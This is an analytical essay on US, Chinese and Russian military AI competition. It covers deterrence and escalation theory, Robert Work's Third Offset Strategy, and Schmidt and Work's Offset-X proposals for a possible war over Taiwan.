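# Military AI Competition Between the Great Powers: Deterrence and the Risk of Escalation

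## What deterrence, stability and escalation mean

The United States, China and Russia are building artificial intelligence into their weapons, intelligence services and command systems. Strategists disagree about whether an American lead in AI would prevent a war with China or make one more likely. Robert Work, who promoted the Third Offset Strategy as US deputy defence secretary, told Eliason in *An Interview with Robert O. Work* (2017) that AI would strengthen American forces enough to deter China and Russia from war. Critics answer that the same programmes give leaders less time to think and more reason to strike first. In *AI, Great Power Competition & National Security* (2022), Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called for a strategy to preserve American leadership, but also warned that putting AI into military systems raises the risk of conflict between the United States and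 its rivals.

Most of these writers have in mind a war over Taiwan, a self-governing island about 130 kilometres from the Chinese mainland at the nearest point. Beijing claims the island as Chinese territory and has not ruled out taking it by force. The United States sells Taiwan arms, but no treaty obliges it to fight. Most American combat power is based in the United States, so, as Work told Eliason, an opponent would begin with the advantage in time, space and local forces.

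The disagreement over whether arming prevents war or provokes it is older than AI. McCallion (2025), in *Grand Strategy*, uses two models from the political scientist Robert Jervis. In the deterrence model, war starts because the defenders look weak, as Britain and France did to Nazi Germany. In the spiral model, which fits 1914 better, states that mainly want to be safe arm themselves, mistake each other's arming for preparation to attack, and arm further. Scholars call this the security dilemma. A government that is unsure of its rival's intentions cannot be sure which model applies, and a policy that suits one is dangerous in the other.

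### What military AI covers

When people picture military AI, they usually think of target recognition, in which a trained model picks out a tank or an aircraft in a camera's view. In June 2025, in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine sent small drones against airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, operators still picked the final targets on their screens, but each drone could correct its course after losing the radio link, identify and rank targets with its own computer vision, and detonate on impact.

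Intelligence analysis uses similar methods to flag changes in satellite images, radar tracks and intercepted messages. Decision support goes further and turns incoming data into options for a commander. The system Work described has machines exchange information while a person watches and steps in when a decision is needed. In a more ambitious version, which the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", AI agents also plan and carry out multi-step tasks.

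Some vehicles and weapons also steer themselves. Russia has used the V2U, a munition that circles over an area until it finds a target and can reportedly choose and attack one without an operator. By December 2026 Pentagon officials were setting deadlines for a proposed Autonomous Warfare Command, as Vincent reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). In cyber operations, Schmidt expected malware that changes its form to escape detection. He also thought that a state with no time to assess an incoming cyberattack might build a system that detects attacks and retaliates automatically.

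AI used for intelligence analysis and decision support may have more effect on whether a war starts than AI used in weapons, because it shapes leaders' understanding of the situation when they decide how to act. Public debate tends to focus on the weapons.

How much control people keep over a weapon is separate from what its software can do. With a human in the loop, a weapon cannot attack until a person approves the target. With a human on the loop, a person supervises the weapon and can intervene, but does not approve each attack. The same weapon can work either way. The American manufacturer Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on whether to attack, which puts the person in the loop. A change of orders could remove that approval step, and a rival would have trouble detecting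 the change.

The US Department of Defense (the Department of War since September 2025) requires, in its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is looser than requiring a human in the loop. Many people believe American policy requires one, which Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, counts among the myths about the subject. The directive's phrase has no agreed definition, and US diplomats said in 2016 that it was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the setting. This was the rule when the White House ordered a 90-day review of the directive in mid-2026.

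### Deterrence and the decision to attack

Deterrence means persuading a rival not to do something, usually by threat. Deterrence by denial prevents an attack by convincing the rival that the attack would fail. Taiwan does this by buying missiles that could sink an invasion fleet in the Taiwan Strait. Deterrence by punishment prevents an attack by threatening harm that would outweigh the attacker's gains, even if the attack succeeded. The United States did this when it threatened to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded Western Europe.

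*What Deters and Why* (Mazarr, Chan and colleagues, 2018), a study for the US Army by the research organisation RAND, reports that some classic theorists thought denial more convincing than punishment. An attacker can see the troops and missiles in its way, but it has to guess whether the defender would carry out a threat of punishment. This is hardest to judge when the defender has promised to protect somebody else, which strategists call extended deterrence. Chinese leaders can be confident that the United States would fight for Hawaii, but less sure that it would fight for Taiwan.

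A threat must also come with a promise not to carry it out if the other side complies. The economist Thomas Schelling, whom McCallion follows here, observed that "one more step and I'll shoot" deters only if the other person believes that stopping will save them.

Schaub (2009), in *When Is Deterrence Necessary?*, sets out the attacker's reasoning as a comparison of expected values. Each possible outcome counts for its benefits less its costs, multiplied by its probability, and the attacker compares the total for attacking with the total for holding back. Suppose, in arbitrary units, that victory brings the attacker 100, defeat costs it 80, and the fighting costs it 10 either way. Leaving things as they are is worth 0. If the attacker puts its chance of winning at p, then attacking is worth

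100p − 80(1 − p) − 10 = 180p − 90

and breaks even at p = 0.5. An attacker who believes that p is 0.6 expects to gain 18, and attacks. Bring the estimate down to 0.4 and the same attacker expects to lose 18, and stays at home. Denial works by pushing p down in this way.

Punishment leaves p unchanged but makes an attack more harmful to the attacker. With a penalty of 20, whether it wins or loses, an attacker at p = 0.6 expects −2 instead of +18. If it sees only a 50% chance that the defender will carry out the threat, the expected penalty is 10, the attack is worth +8, and deterrence fails.

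Deterrence depends on the attacker's own estimate of p, its chance of success. Mazarr and colleagues give Japan in 1941 as a leading case of a government that went to war despite strong evidence that it would end badly. This is a problem for deterrence that relies on software. Nuclear warheads can at least be counted, as Schmidt notes, but an AI system's abilities change and are hard to track from outside. An American advantage hidden in classified programs could decide a war yet fail to deter it. A Chinese leadership that overrated its own programs could attack when its real chance of success was 0.3.

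The value of 0 for the status quo is as questionable as the value of p. Mazarr and colleagues analysed 39 cases of American extended deterrence since 1945, studied four conflicts or standoffs in depth, and concluded that attackers seem to act from desperation more often than from opportunism. A desperate government that believes Taiwan is slipping away for good might value waiting at −30. Attacking at p = 0.4 is still worth −18, so it attacks. Steps meant to deter can help bring this about if they convince the other side that time is against it. The calculation also treats war as a single decision, whereas the same study found that governments usually drift towards it over months or years.

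### Stability and striking first

Strategic stability is a condition in which rivals have little incentive to strike first in a crisis (crisis stability) or to build more or better weapons in peacetime (arms-race stability).

The early Cold War lacked crisis stability. Kurita's *Revisiting Strategic Stability*, a study from Japan's defence research institute, describes how American planners in the 1950s came to fear that a surprise attack would destroy their bombers. Making the force safer would take years, so in the meantime they planned to strike at the first sign that Moscow was preparing to attack. Soviet planners had the same fear about their own forces and made much the same plan. Each side's plan gave the other a reason to strike sooner. Later, forces that could survive a first strike and retaliate removed much of that pressure.

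Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, illustrates arms-race stability with the case of the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. In early 1962 Khrushchev learned that the Americans had examined a plan for a first strike during the Berlin crisis of the previous summer. The news helped prompt him to send missiles to Cuba, and worry that his forces might not survive an attack seems also to have led him to order a large build-up of long-range weapons. Acton sees the two parts of stability as one phenomenon on different timescales. A government that fears for its forces may fire them within minutes, disperse them within days, or build more over years.

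Acton would limit the term to nuclear weapons and to one motive for using them, the fear that a rival is about to use them first. He still includes conventional weapons that could destroy nuclear forces or the means of operating them, and AI that helped to find those forces would also qualify. The argument about Taiwan needs a wider meaning, because a first strike there might well consist of ordinary missiles fired at airfields and ships. Diplomats also cannot assume that they share a meaning. Much of the Chinese literature that Acton surveyed held that the classic concept presumes a balance between the two sides, so it does not apply directly to a weaker China facing a stronger United States.

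Stability does not guarantee peace either. If neither side can use nuclear weapons without being destroyed in return, a government may conclude that it can fight a conventional war safely. Kurita considers this problem, known as the stability-instability paradox, a serious danger in today's nuclear rivalries. McCallion, who wants fewer American commitments abroad, doubts that leaders think this way, and finds one main example of conventional war between nuclear powers, the short Kargil War between India and Pakistan in 1999. One case is thin evidence for the paradox, but there have been so few pairs of nuclear rivals that the rarity of such wars is not very reassuring.

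A first strike can be pre-emptive or preventive. In a pre-emptive attack, a government strikes because it believes its rival is about to. Karl Mueller and colleagues, in RAND's *Striking First* (2006), treat Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967 as the model case. In a preventive attack, a government strikes because it expects the balance of power to worsen and would rather fight now. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981 and the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 were both preventive. True pre-emption is rare, and governments do not always choose it even when striking first would give them a military advantage. In October 1973, Israel considered striking Egypt first but held back because the political damage looked too great.

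An AI race could create either motive. A government that expects its rival's lead to widen has a preventive reason to act, which means the status quo is worth less than zero in the sum above. The sum for pre-emption is different because it must include the risk that a government that waits will be hit first.

### Escalation

*Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 RAND monograph, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a line at least one side considers important. Much escalation is deliberate, as when a government that is losing widens the war or brings in new weapons. Deterrence is the remedy for that kind, but the argument over AI is more often about escalation that nobody planned.

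Inadvertent escalation occurs when a state acts deliberately but does not foresee the effect on its rival. In late 1950 American-led forces drove north through Korea. Officials in Washington considered the possibility that China would intervene and dismissed it. China sent in its army, and two more years of war followed. Later work with Chinese records suggests that the crossing of the 38th parallel provoked Beijing. Historians had long assumed that it was the advance towards the Yalu River, much further north on the Chinese border. Beijing had tried to warn the Americans, but too subtly, and did not realise that they had missed the warning.

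Accidental escalation results from an act that no responsible leader intended, such as an aircrew bombing the wrong target or a drone with a faulty navigation system straying over a border and opening fire. Training, clear rules of engagement and firm control over one's own forces reduce that risk. They would not have prevented the escalation in Korea, where the troops went where their commanders sent them. Threats would not have helped either, because they cannot deter a government from a step it does not know is provocative. The government has to learn which actions the other side would find provocative.

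*Dangerous Thresholds* had already raised this concern about the United States and China. Military doctrine in both countries stressed surprise, speed and deep strikes, and neither country seemed to consider how the other might react to them in a limited war. The monograph also argued more generally that technology that lets a force fight faster lets it cross escalation thresholds faster.

*Wars Are Not Accidents*, from the MIT Center for International Studies, points out that history offers few examples of wars that broke out without policymakers' authorisation. Korea is no exception, since Beijing chose to intervene, though the Americans had failed to foresee that their own advance would lead it to do so.

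## Robert Work's Third Offset Strategy

Robert Work became US deputy defence secretary in May 2014. American forces had spent more than a decade fighting insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan while China and Russia bought long-range missiles. That year the defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, warned that the United States could no longer take for granted its dominance at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace, according to the Congressional Research Service's *What Next for the Third Offset Strategy?* (2017). In November Hagel announced a programme to restore the American lead and put Work in charge. People soon called it the Third Offset Strategy. An offset strategy uses technology and new ways of fighting to cancel a rival's advantage instead of matching it.

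Work worried about the spread of the battle network, the linked sensors, command posts and weapons that a modern force uses to find and strike targets. His usual example is British air defence in 1940. Radar and spotters with binoculars detected German bombers, staff in underground command posts interpreted the reports, and fighters and anti-aircraft guns attacked the bombers. A modern network does the same with satellites and guided missiles, over a whole region. Work told Manea in *The Role of Offset Strategies in Restoring Conventional Deterrence* (2018) that China and Russia had reached rough parity with the United States in this kind of warfare, though only near their own borders. They had also invested in cyber weapons, jamming and anti-satellite weapons that could break up the American network.

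They would expect to fight near their own borders. An American force crossing the Pacific would have to get past long-range missiles and then face an opponent as well armed as itself, under cyberattack and jamming throughout. In a December 2015 speech, published as *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (2015), Work cited eastern Ukraine as an indication of such conditions. Ukrainian commanders had reported that concentrated artillery fire hit them within minutes of their transmitting by radio.

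### The two earlier offsets

Work believed the United States had solved a similar problem twice before. In the 1950s President Eisenhower asked how many divisions NATO would need to deter a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. The answer was 92, far more than he was willing to pay for. He instead armed a smaller force with battlefield nuclear weapons and threatened to use them.

By the 1970s the Soviet Union had caught up in nuclear arms, and few people still believed that Washington would start a nuclear exchange over a conventional attack. Pentagon planners proposed smaller nuclear weapons, but political leaders rejected them as too likely to lead to a larger nuclear war. The alternative was conventional weapons that hardly ever missed. In 1976 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began a project called Assault Breaker. It linked airborne sensors that could spot Soviet armour far behind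 the front to missiles that could destroy it. A Soviet war game in 1979 suggested that such a network could break up an invasion without nuclear weapons. In 1984 Marshal Ogarkov, the head of the Soviet General Staff, said these weapons could be roughly as effective on the battlefield as tactical nuclear weapons.

Work concluded that both offsets had deterred Moscow. His evidence for the first is that Soviet planners redesigned their invasion to push armoured groups so deep into NATO's rear that its leaders would be unable or unwilling to use nuclear weapons. The new plan shows that they took the weapons seriously, but also that they were still looking for a way to invade. Work acknowledged in Brookings' *Investing in the Future of U.S. Defense During a Time of Transition* (2016) that some people think the first offset failed.

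His case for the second offset is better, because on his account Soviet officers came to expect that a conventional invasion would fail, which is deterrence by denial. It is still unclear whether Soviet leaders would otherwise have invaded. *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018*, a RAND study by Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues (2021), points out that no Warsaw Pact invasion ever tested either offset, so nobody can prove that they worked. People often cite the 1991 Gulf War as a substitute test, but Iraq's army was far weaker than the Soviet one, and by Work's own figure only about 8% of the weapons dropped were guided.

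The two leads also lasted for different reasons. The first was losing credibility by the end of the 1950s, as Soviet nuclear forces grew, and was gone by the 1970s. Work dates the second from 1989 to about 2014. The Soviet Union had collapsed and Russia was weak, so for much of that time the United States had no great-power rival trying hard to catch up. Those 25 years are therefore a poor guide to how long a lead over China would last.

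The neat sequence of offsets is partly a product of hindsight. Nobody in Eisenhower's administration spoke of a "first offset". In 2014, Work watched a YouTube video of a talk by Paul Kaminski, a veteran of the stealth aircraft programme, and took the idea of a series from it. Gentile and colleagues treat the story as a useful myth that helped Work get the Pentagon to act.

### Putting AI into the network

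Work asked the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, how to improve the American battle network. The board told him that the one competition the United States had to dominate was in AI and autonomy. Work planned to add machine learning to every part of the network. Sensors would pick out patterns sooner, commanders would get better options faster, weapons would hit more precisely, and spare parts would arrive where units needed them.

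In the 2015 speech, Work described how this might look in a fight at sea. An American force fires seven missiles at a group of enemy ships. One flies high, records how the ships defend themselves, and sends back data on anything it does not recognise. Software works out a response and passes it to the mission commander, who changes the instructions for the next seven missiles, making them harder to stop than the first seven.

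An attacker fighting near home counts on winning before American forces can arrive or recover. A network that finds and hits the invasion force faster gives the attacker less time and so lowers its chance of success. This deters an attack only if the attacker knows it beforehand, so Work wanted to reveal some capabilities for deterrence and hide others for use in war.

Work listed five building blocks, under the general heading of human-machine collaboration and combat teaming:

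- Learning machines handle more data than people can, or react faster. Israel's Iron Dome works out where an incoming rocket will land and holds its fire if the rocket is heading for open ground. C4ISRNET reported another example from 2016, in which software pieced together social media posts that tracked a Russian missile launcher around the time a missile brought down the airliner MH17 over Ukraine.
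- Human-machine collaboration means that software helps a person to decide. The helmet of an F-35 pilot merges information from all around the aircraft into one display. Work also cited a 2005 chess tournament in which two amateurs with three computers beat grandmasters and chess machines. That example has aged badly, since chess programs are now so strong that a human partner adds little.
- Assisted human operations give a soldier wearable electronics, a heads-up display or perhaps a powered exoskeleton.
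- Human-machine combat teaming pairs crewed and uncrewed vehicles, as when the Army's Apache helicopter works with the Gray Eagle drone.
- Network-enabled autonomous weapons keep working under jamming and cyberattack. The Pentagon was modifying its Small Diameter Bomb to find its target without GPS.

Work insisted that people would make every offensive decision to kill. He would let machines decide only where people are too slow, mainly in cyber defence, electronic warfare and missile defence. The Navy's Aegis air defence system, for example, has had an automatic setting since 1986.

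At Brookings, Work gave the example of an American air commander who, before a battle near Saipan in 1944, told his pilots to attack a carrier if they found one, failing that a battleship, failing that a heavy cruiser, and so on. Work said an autonomous weapon could follow the same orders, with a human in control because a human had set the priorities. But the weapon would choose the actual ship and nobody would have to approve that attack, so by the usual definition there would be no human in the loop.

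War on the Rocks' *Is the U.S. Military's Plan to Keep its Edge Fatally Flawed?* objected that the five technologies did not seem to address the central difficulty of getting American forces into the theatre. Work's best reply came later, when he described to Manea a NATO network of uncrewed sensors and containers full of missiles, placed in allied countries before any war so that they would not have to break in. In that design, though, deterrence depends at least as much on where the missiles are as on the AI that directs them.

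### Parity in nuclear arms, superiority in the rest

Work fits all this into what he calls "comprehensive strategic stability", a condition in which major war between large powers is unlikely. The concept is broader than the usual meaning of strategic stability and has three pillars. The first, strategic deterrence, covers nuclear weapons and cyberattacks on a country's infrastructure. The second, conventional deterrence, is meant to prevent other wars between states. The third is keeping day-to-day competition under control. Crisis management links daily competition to conventional deterrence, and escalation control links conventional to strategic deterrence. The Third Offset dealt only with conventional deterrence.

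Work accepts parity in nuclear arms, because each side can destroy the other. In conventional arms he wants clear superiority, because an evenly matched rival might think it could win a war without crossing the nuclear threshold. When Manea raised the historian James Lacey's finding that shifts in power double the chance of war, and that shifts towards parity are the most dangerous, Work took it as support for restoring the American lead.

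The finding also weakens Work's argument, because restoring the American lead would be another shift in power and could give Beijing a motive for preventive war. Work calls the United States a status quo power, but that is unlikely to reassure Beijing, which wants to change the status quo by ending Taiwan's separation.

### China's strategy and the reward for firing first

In Work's view, given in an October 2018 interview published as *China's Competitive Strategy* (2019), Chinese strategy has five parts. China steals technology to save years of research. It prepares to cripple the American battle network, with jammers for every radar and link and long-range missiles to shoot down radar aircraft. It plans to fire effectively first. It keeps some weapons secret to use at the start of a war. It aims to lead the world in AI by 2030.

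China builds missiles that outrange their American counterparts, so that it can hit American forces before they can hit back. One of them, the DF-21 "carrier killer", can reach a ship more than 800 miles away. Work thought that Chinese planners had studied the Gulf War and decided not to copy American air power, because a first-class missile force is easier to build and train. A missile force also gives less warning of an attack, because its units can drive to their launch points under cover of an exercise, while an air offensive requires visible stockpiling of fuel and bombs.

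Work and his former aide Greg Grant went further in CNAS's *Beating the Americans at Their Own Game* (2019), which described China as carrying out its own offset strategy against the United States. The Diplomat's *Is China Pulling Off Its Own 'Offset' Strategy?* (2019) noted that this recast the Third Offset as a way to disrupt China's offset. All of this is an American reading of Chinese plans, and Work admitted that some of it, such as the extent of China's secret weapons, was assumption.

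Work's most troubling claim is that guided weapons in general favour the attacker. The side that first damages the other's network and most valuable targets gains a compounding advantage, so the incentive to pre-empt is very high and crises become less stable. Work uses "pre-empt" loosely, for any surprise first salvo, whether or not the attacker expects to be attacked. The military advantage of going first is the same in either case.

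An example with invented numbers shows how large that advantage can be and what could shrink it. Suppose the United States and China each have 100 missile launchers. Each launcher fires once, and every missile that gets past the defences destroys one enemy launcher. One side fires all its missiles, and the other then fires back from its surviving launchers.

| Share of missiles that defences stop | Launchers left if China fires first | Launchers left if the US fires first |
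|---|---|---|
| Both sides stop 40% | US 40, China 76 | US 76, China 40 |
| Both sides stop 80% | US 80, China 84 | US 84, China 80 |
| US stops 80%, China stops 40% | US 80, China 52 | US 92, China 40 |

Whoever fires first comes out far ahead when both sides have weak defences, but the order hardly matters when both have strong ones. The last row, in which the United States has the lead, is closest to what Work wanted. China comes off worse in that case whoever fires first, which gives it a good reason not to start a war. But if Chinese leaders became convinced that war was coming, they would still do better to fire first and keep 52 launchers than to wait and keep 40. American superiority could therefore deter a war in peacetime and still leave China an incentive to strike first in a crisis.

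Whether AI weakens that incentive depends on where it is used. Work's defensive idea, Raid Breaker, combined autonomous sensors and command systems with cheap, very fast projectiles fired from guns. An attacker would need bigger and costlier salvos to get through. The idea works only if each defensive shot costs much less than the missile it stops, and in 2018 interceptors still cost much more. Work also wanted to replace a few large radar aircraft with many dispersed systems, some of them uncrewed, so that no single salvo could blind the whole force.

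AI that improves targeting has the opposite effect, because more of the first salvo hits something important. Several of Work's other proposals were similar, including attacks on China's own network, longer-range missiles and a Tomahawk that could strike ships. This is much the same as the Chinese plan that alarmed him. Work found it hard to imagine the United States launching a surprise attack, but Chinese planners cannot rely on his view when they plan their defences. He also mentioned the worry that automated warning systems might report an attack that was not happening. He said that people had always had to interpret ambiguous signs, and that the Pentagon did not yet have all the answers.

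### Technology that anyone can buy

CNA's *AI and Autonomy* points out that the Pentagon paid for most of the technology behind the first two offsets. Commercial companies, however, were driving AI, and they sold to everyone. Matt Turpin, a Pentagon official at the time, illustrated the change to Gentile and colleagues with the example of Teddy Ruxpin, a talking toy bear from the 1980s. Washington had blocked its export to the Soviet Union because it feared Soviet engineers would copy the electronics. Turpin said that by the mid-2010s, China would have been supplying the parts.

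Work accepted most of this objection. He told Manea that the new technologies were unlikely to bring a lasting lead like the earlier ones did, and by late 2018 he thought China had already caught up in computer vision, machine learning and language processing. He compared the situation to the years between the world wars, when every major army could obtain tanks, radios and aircraft, and Germany gained its advantage by combining them in a new way of fighting. He thought the United States would have to be a "fast leader", always a little ahead of fast followers.

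For this reason Work repeatedly said that organisation and doctrine mattered more than devices. When asked in 2016 what he was proudest of, he cited changes such as a new centre where the military and intelligence agencies would jointly plan how to protect satellites, rather than any technology. He told Eliason about a shared archive of more than 250 wargames, built to let the armed services learn from one another's results. He also had great faith in young Americans used to acting on their own initiative, though he would not promise that this advantage would last.

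Good organisation is harder to copy than software, so relying on it is a reasonable answer to the problem of diffusion, but it is also hard to get right. The US Army reorganised its divisions for a nuclear battlefield in 1956 but had given up by 1961 because the technology was not ready. An advantage in organisation may also do little to deter, because a rival can see a missile test more easily than it can judge how well a headquarters works.

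### After 2017

Work left office in July 2017. His successor, Patrick Shanahan, a former Boeing executive, chaired only one meeting of the panel that had driven the Third Offset, and the panel stopped meeting in mid-2018. The name fell out of use, although James Mattis, the new defence secretary, did not reject the ideas. He told General Paul Selva, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that the Third Offset was a way of getting new capabilities, not a strategy.

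Many of the ideas survived in the National Defense Strategy of 2018, which put competition between states ahead of terrorism and listed AI and autonomy among the most important technologies. Gentile and colleagues count this as a success, though they relied heavily on interviews with people who had worked on the programme and were inclined to see the document as their victory. They are more cautious about the original aim, since the Third Offset produced no set of capabilities during its short life that cancelled out China's or Russia's. Funding was also modest. Work told Eliason that the Pentagon had put about $25 billion into new demonstrations and development over three budget years, which is a little over 1% of its spending. The offset idea returned in 2022 with Offset-X, a proposal that 19FortyFive's *Offset-X* (2022) places in the same series of offset strategies.

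## Schmidt and Work's case for restoring deterrence through AI

After Work left the Pentagon in 2017, he kept developing the offset idea with Eric Schmidt. They had met at the Pentagon in 2016, when Schmidt headed the Defense Innovation Board, a panel that matched the department's needs with commercial technology. In their Atlantic essay *How to Stop the Next World War* (2022), they recalled that they had both concluded the United States was risking a catastrophic defeat by failing to adapt to new ways of fighting.

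Congress gave Schmidt and Work a chance to act on this when it created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Schmidt chaired with Work as vice chair. *AI and Warfare*, a chapter of the commission's 2021 final report, describes how a force attacks a target today. A sensor detects the target, and the data passes through a series of people until it reaches a ship or aircraft that can shoot. AI would take over some of the steps in between, and could eventually turn this chain into a web in which many sensors and weapons share data at once. The commissioners expected the advantage to go to the military with the best data, algorithms, networks and weapons, and the best ideas for using them together. They thought the Pentagon still saw war as a contest of massed forces and big platforms, and they wanted it to be "AI-ready" by 2025.

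In 2021 Schmidt and Ylli Bajraktari, who had run the commission's staff, founded a non-profit, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP). Work joined its board of advisers. SCSP proposed Offset-X in 2022, Schmidt and Work presented it to general readers in the Atlantic that December, and longer reports followed in 2023 and 2025. SCSP's staff wrote both reports and state that neither is a consensus of the experts they consulted, so the details should be attributed to the project rather than to Schmidt or Work personally, though Schmidt signed the opening letters and Greg Grant, Work's former aide, co-wrote the 2023 report.

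### The premises

Schmidt, Work and SCSP's staff build their case on four premises:

- AI increasingly decides how fast a military can act and how good its decisions are.
- China is designing its forces to exploit American weaknesses.
- American military superiority has kept the peace between the great powers.
- Restoring that superiority would deter a war.

The claim about decisions appears most forcefully in Schmidt and Bajraktari's letter for *Offset-X Evolved* (Lyons, Ryseff and colleagues, 2025). They argue that no commander can plan a battle involving a million drones without AI. This is convincing for air defence or for directing large numbers of drones, where there is too much data for people to handle. It is less convincing for the decision to go to war, since more data might not have helped the officials who misjudged China in 1950.

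*Offset-X* (2023) presents the SCSP staff's evidence for the claim about China. It largely matches Work's account of a plan to cripple the American battle network, which the Chinese military calls system destruction warfare. In a war over Taiwan, American forces would have to fight within days, without the months of safe build-up they had before the 1991 Gulf War. This premise is the best supported, but it concerns how China would fight and does little to explain what would make its leaders decide to go to war.

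The case depends heavily on the claim that American military superiority kept the peace, but this claim has the weakest support. Schmidt and Work credit American primacy with protecting the homeland, world trade and democracy, and SCSP's staff credit it with nearly 80 years of stability in the Indo-Pacific. Yet for much of that time the United States had no such superiority over the Soviet Union, and the two earlier offsets were responses to Soviet strength. China also fought American troops in Korea when it had no nuclear weapons and the United States did. Peace between the great powers lasted through long periods of parity, so nuclear weapons and alliances may explain it at least as well as American primacy does.

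Schmidt and Work's case also depends on technological superiority leading to deterrence. The Stimson Center, a Washington research organisation, discusses their offset as part of a broader criticism of treating such superiority as a strategy rather than an instrument of one. 19FortyFive also observed that offsets are not strategies in the classic sense. The objection matters for Taiwan because Beijing has to judge whether Washington would fight at all. Better drones do not settle that question, though they may make American intervention a little more believable if fewer Americans would die.

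SCSP's staff also rely on American strengths other than technology. In 2023 they listed several that China would find hard to copy, including experience of complex joint operations, junior leaders who act on their own initiative, and a large network of allies. (China has one formal ally, North Korea.) On this view AI makes existing strengths more useful, which is close to Work's old point that organisation matters more than devices.

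### Five objectives for American forces

The 2023 report gives American forces five objectives. The table sorts them by how they would change the attacker's calculation described earlier.

| Objective | China's chance of success | China's costs |
|---|---|---|
| Make war cheaper for the United States and its allies and dearer for China | Lower, if heavy losses stop the invasion | Higher |
| Make China's existing weapons and plans ineffective | Lower | Little change |
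| Make American actions harder to predict | Less certain, but not necessarily lower | Slightly higher, since China must prepare for more outcomes |
| Shift risk from people to machines, and from expensive systems to cheap ones | Lower, if American commanders accept losses they would once have avoided | Higher, if cheap drones use up costly missiles |
| Strengthen the ability to send forces into heavily defended areas | Lower | Higher, if more invasion ships and aircraft are lost |

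Small changes of both kinds add up. In the earlier example, a government with a 0.6 chance of winning expected to gain 18 from attacking. If its chance falls to 0.55, it still expects to gain 9. If the cost of fighting doubles instead, from 10 to 20, the government expects to gain 8. If both happen, it expects to lose 1, so it does not attack.

The staff proposes making China's weapons less effective, mainly by making American forces harder to cripple. Units would spread out, protect their equipment better and train to keep fighting after the network fails. Of the five objectives, this one does the most for crisis stability because it reduces the advantage of firing first.

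Unpredictability is a less reliable deterrent. If Chinese leaders cannot tell whether their chance of winning is 0.3 or 0.9 and think the two equally likely, the average is still 0.6 and the expected gain is still 18. Uncertainty deters them only if they fear a disaster more than they value an equal chance of an easy victory. SCSP's staff think uncertainty would deter them, because the Chinese military plans its wars in great detail and the leadership lacks confidence in its own commanders. That is plausible for a cautious government in peacetime, but a desperate one might take the gamble.

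The staff also propose attacking Chinese leaders' confidence more directly. One of Offset-X's ten components is to undermine China's command systems, and another is to undermine its censorship so that Chinese people hear something other than state propaganda. Threatening to do this only in wartime might deter Beijing from attacking. But if Beijing thought it was already happening, it would expect to suffer the harm whether or not it attacked, so the threat would deter it much less.

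### Sensing, AI and autonomy

By September 2025 the commission's deadline for an AI-ready military had arrived, and Lyons and colleagues judged the Pentagon's progress uneven. They proposed a new way of waging war in which many cheap sensors, from satellites to underwater microphones, would collect information. AI would turn it into decisions faster than an opponent could, and large numbers of inexpensive autonomous machines would do much of the fighting. For the decision-making they drew on a 2020 paper by Work, who wanted "AI-enabled algorithmic operations" to make the American battle network faster than its rivals.

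Schmidt and Work illustrate the idea with a crisis in the Pacific. Satellites see missile units moving, underwater sensors detect submarines leaving port, and cyber intelligence picks up more traffic on the opponent's networks. Each report might mean little by itself, but software combines them and sends the result to every American and allied unit that needs it.

In another example, missiles fly towards an American carrier group while ballistic missiles threaten an Army air defence battery on land. An AI "battle manager" ranks the threats and proposes a joint response. Fighters would attack the aircraft or ships that launched the missiles, naval defences would fire interceptors, and the Army battery would take data from Air Force radars and prepare to fire on the launch sites. Cyber units would disrupt the opponent's command networks. People approve the whole plan, or adjust it, before the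 missiles arrive.

In this example, a human approves two very different actions together. Shooting down an incoming missile is purely defensive, but firing on the launch sites could mean attacking the Chinese mainland, and a president might want more time to consider that than the missile's flight allows. An officer with seconds to approve both as a single package could easily treat them alike. The risk would be smaller if the software presented them separately and left attacks on the mainland to a higher authority.

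The autonomous part of the concept is mostly about cost and numbers. An opponent can now force American ships to fire expensive interceptors at cheap drones. Lyons and colleagues want to reverse this by fielding machines that are cheap enough to lose and quick to replace. They favor buying less equipment built to last for decades and more that factories can produce quickly, because early models will soon be destroyed or out of date. Sensors would send battlefield data back to engineers, who could use it to improve the next batch.

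### An imagined defeat and a choice of strategy

Lyons and colleagues open their report with a scenario they call hypothetical but plausible, in which the United States loses a war over Taiwan in 2027. China surrounds the island with larger and larger exercises, and American forces go on alert. They cannot stay on alert indefinitely because ships and aircraft need repairs, other crises distract officials, and fewer and fewer people heed the warnings. China then attacks and takes Washington by surprise.

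Cheap American drones, positioned before the war, disrupt the landing as planned. But tens of thousands of drones are lost in the first days, and American factories are only beginning to make replacements while China's are already working at full capacity. Front-line troops report software faults and wait weeks for a fix. Japanese and Australian forces fight well, but separately from the Americans, and several Southeast Asian governments delay or refuse access to bases.

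The story shows what Schmidt and Work fear, but it is not evidence that a war would go this way, since they chose the ending. It also fits awkwardly with their later claim that strategic surprise has become "vanishingly rare", because in the story the sensors work and people misread what they see. China attacks even though American companies lead the world in AI throughout. The United States lacks the factories to replace its losses and an organisation that can use what its companies invent. The story is a good argument for reforming the Pentagon, but it gives less support to the idea that a lead in AI deters.

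The report then compares four strategies. Lyons and colleagues believe that the age of "hyperpower", when the United States could defeat any likely combination of enemies at once, is over. They believe it is also losing "overmatch", the ability to beat any one rival, because Chinese missiles threaten aircraft carriers and the bases on Guam and Okinawa. They reject restraint, arguing that a retreat would weaken deterrence, leave openings for China and Russia, and damage American trade. They add that major wars have always drawn the United States in eventually. They argue that an offset is cheaper than matching China ship for ship and does not require giving up American leadership.

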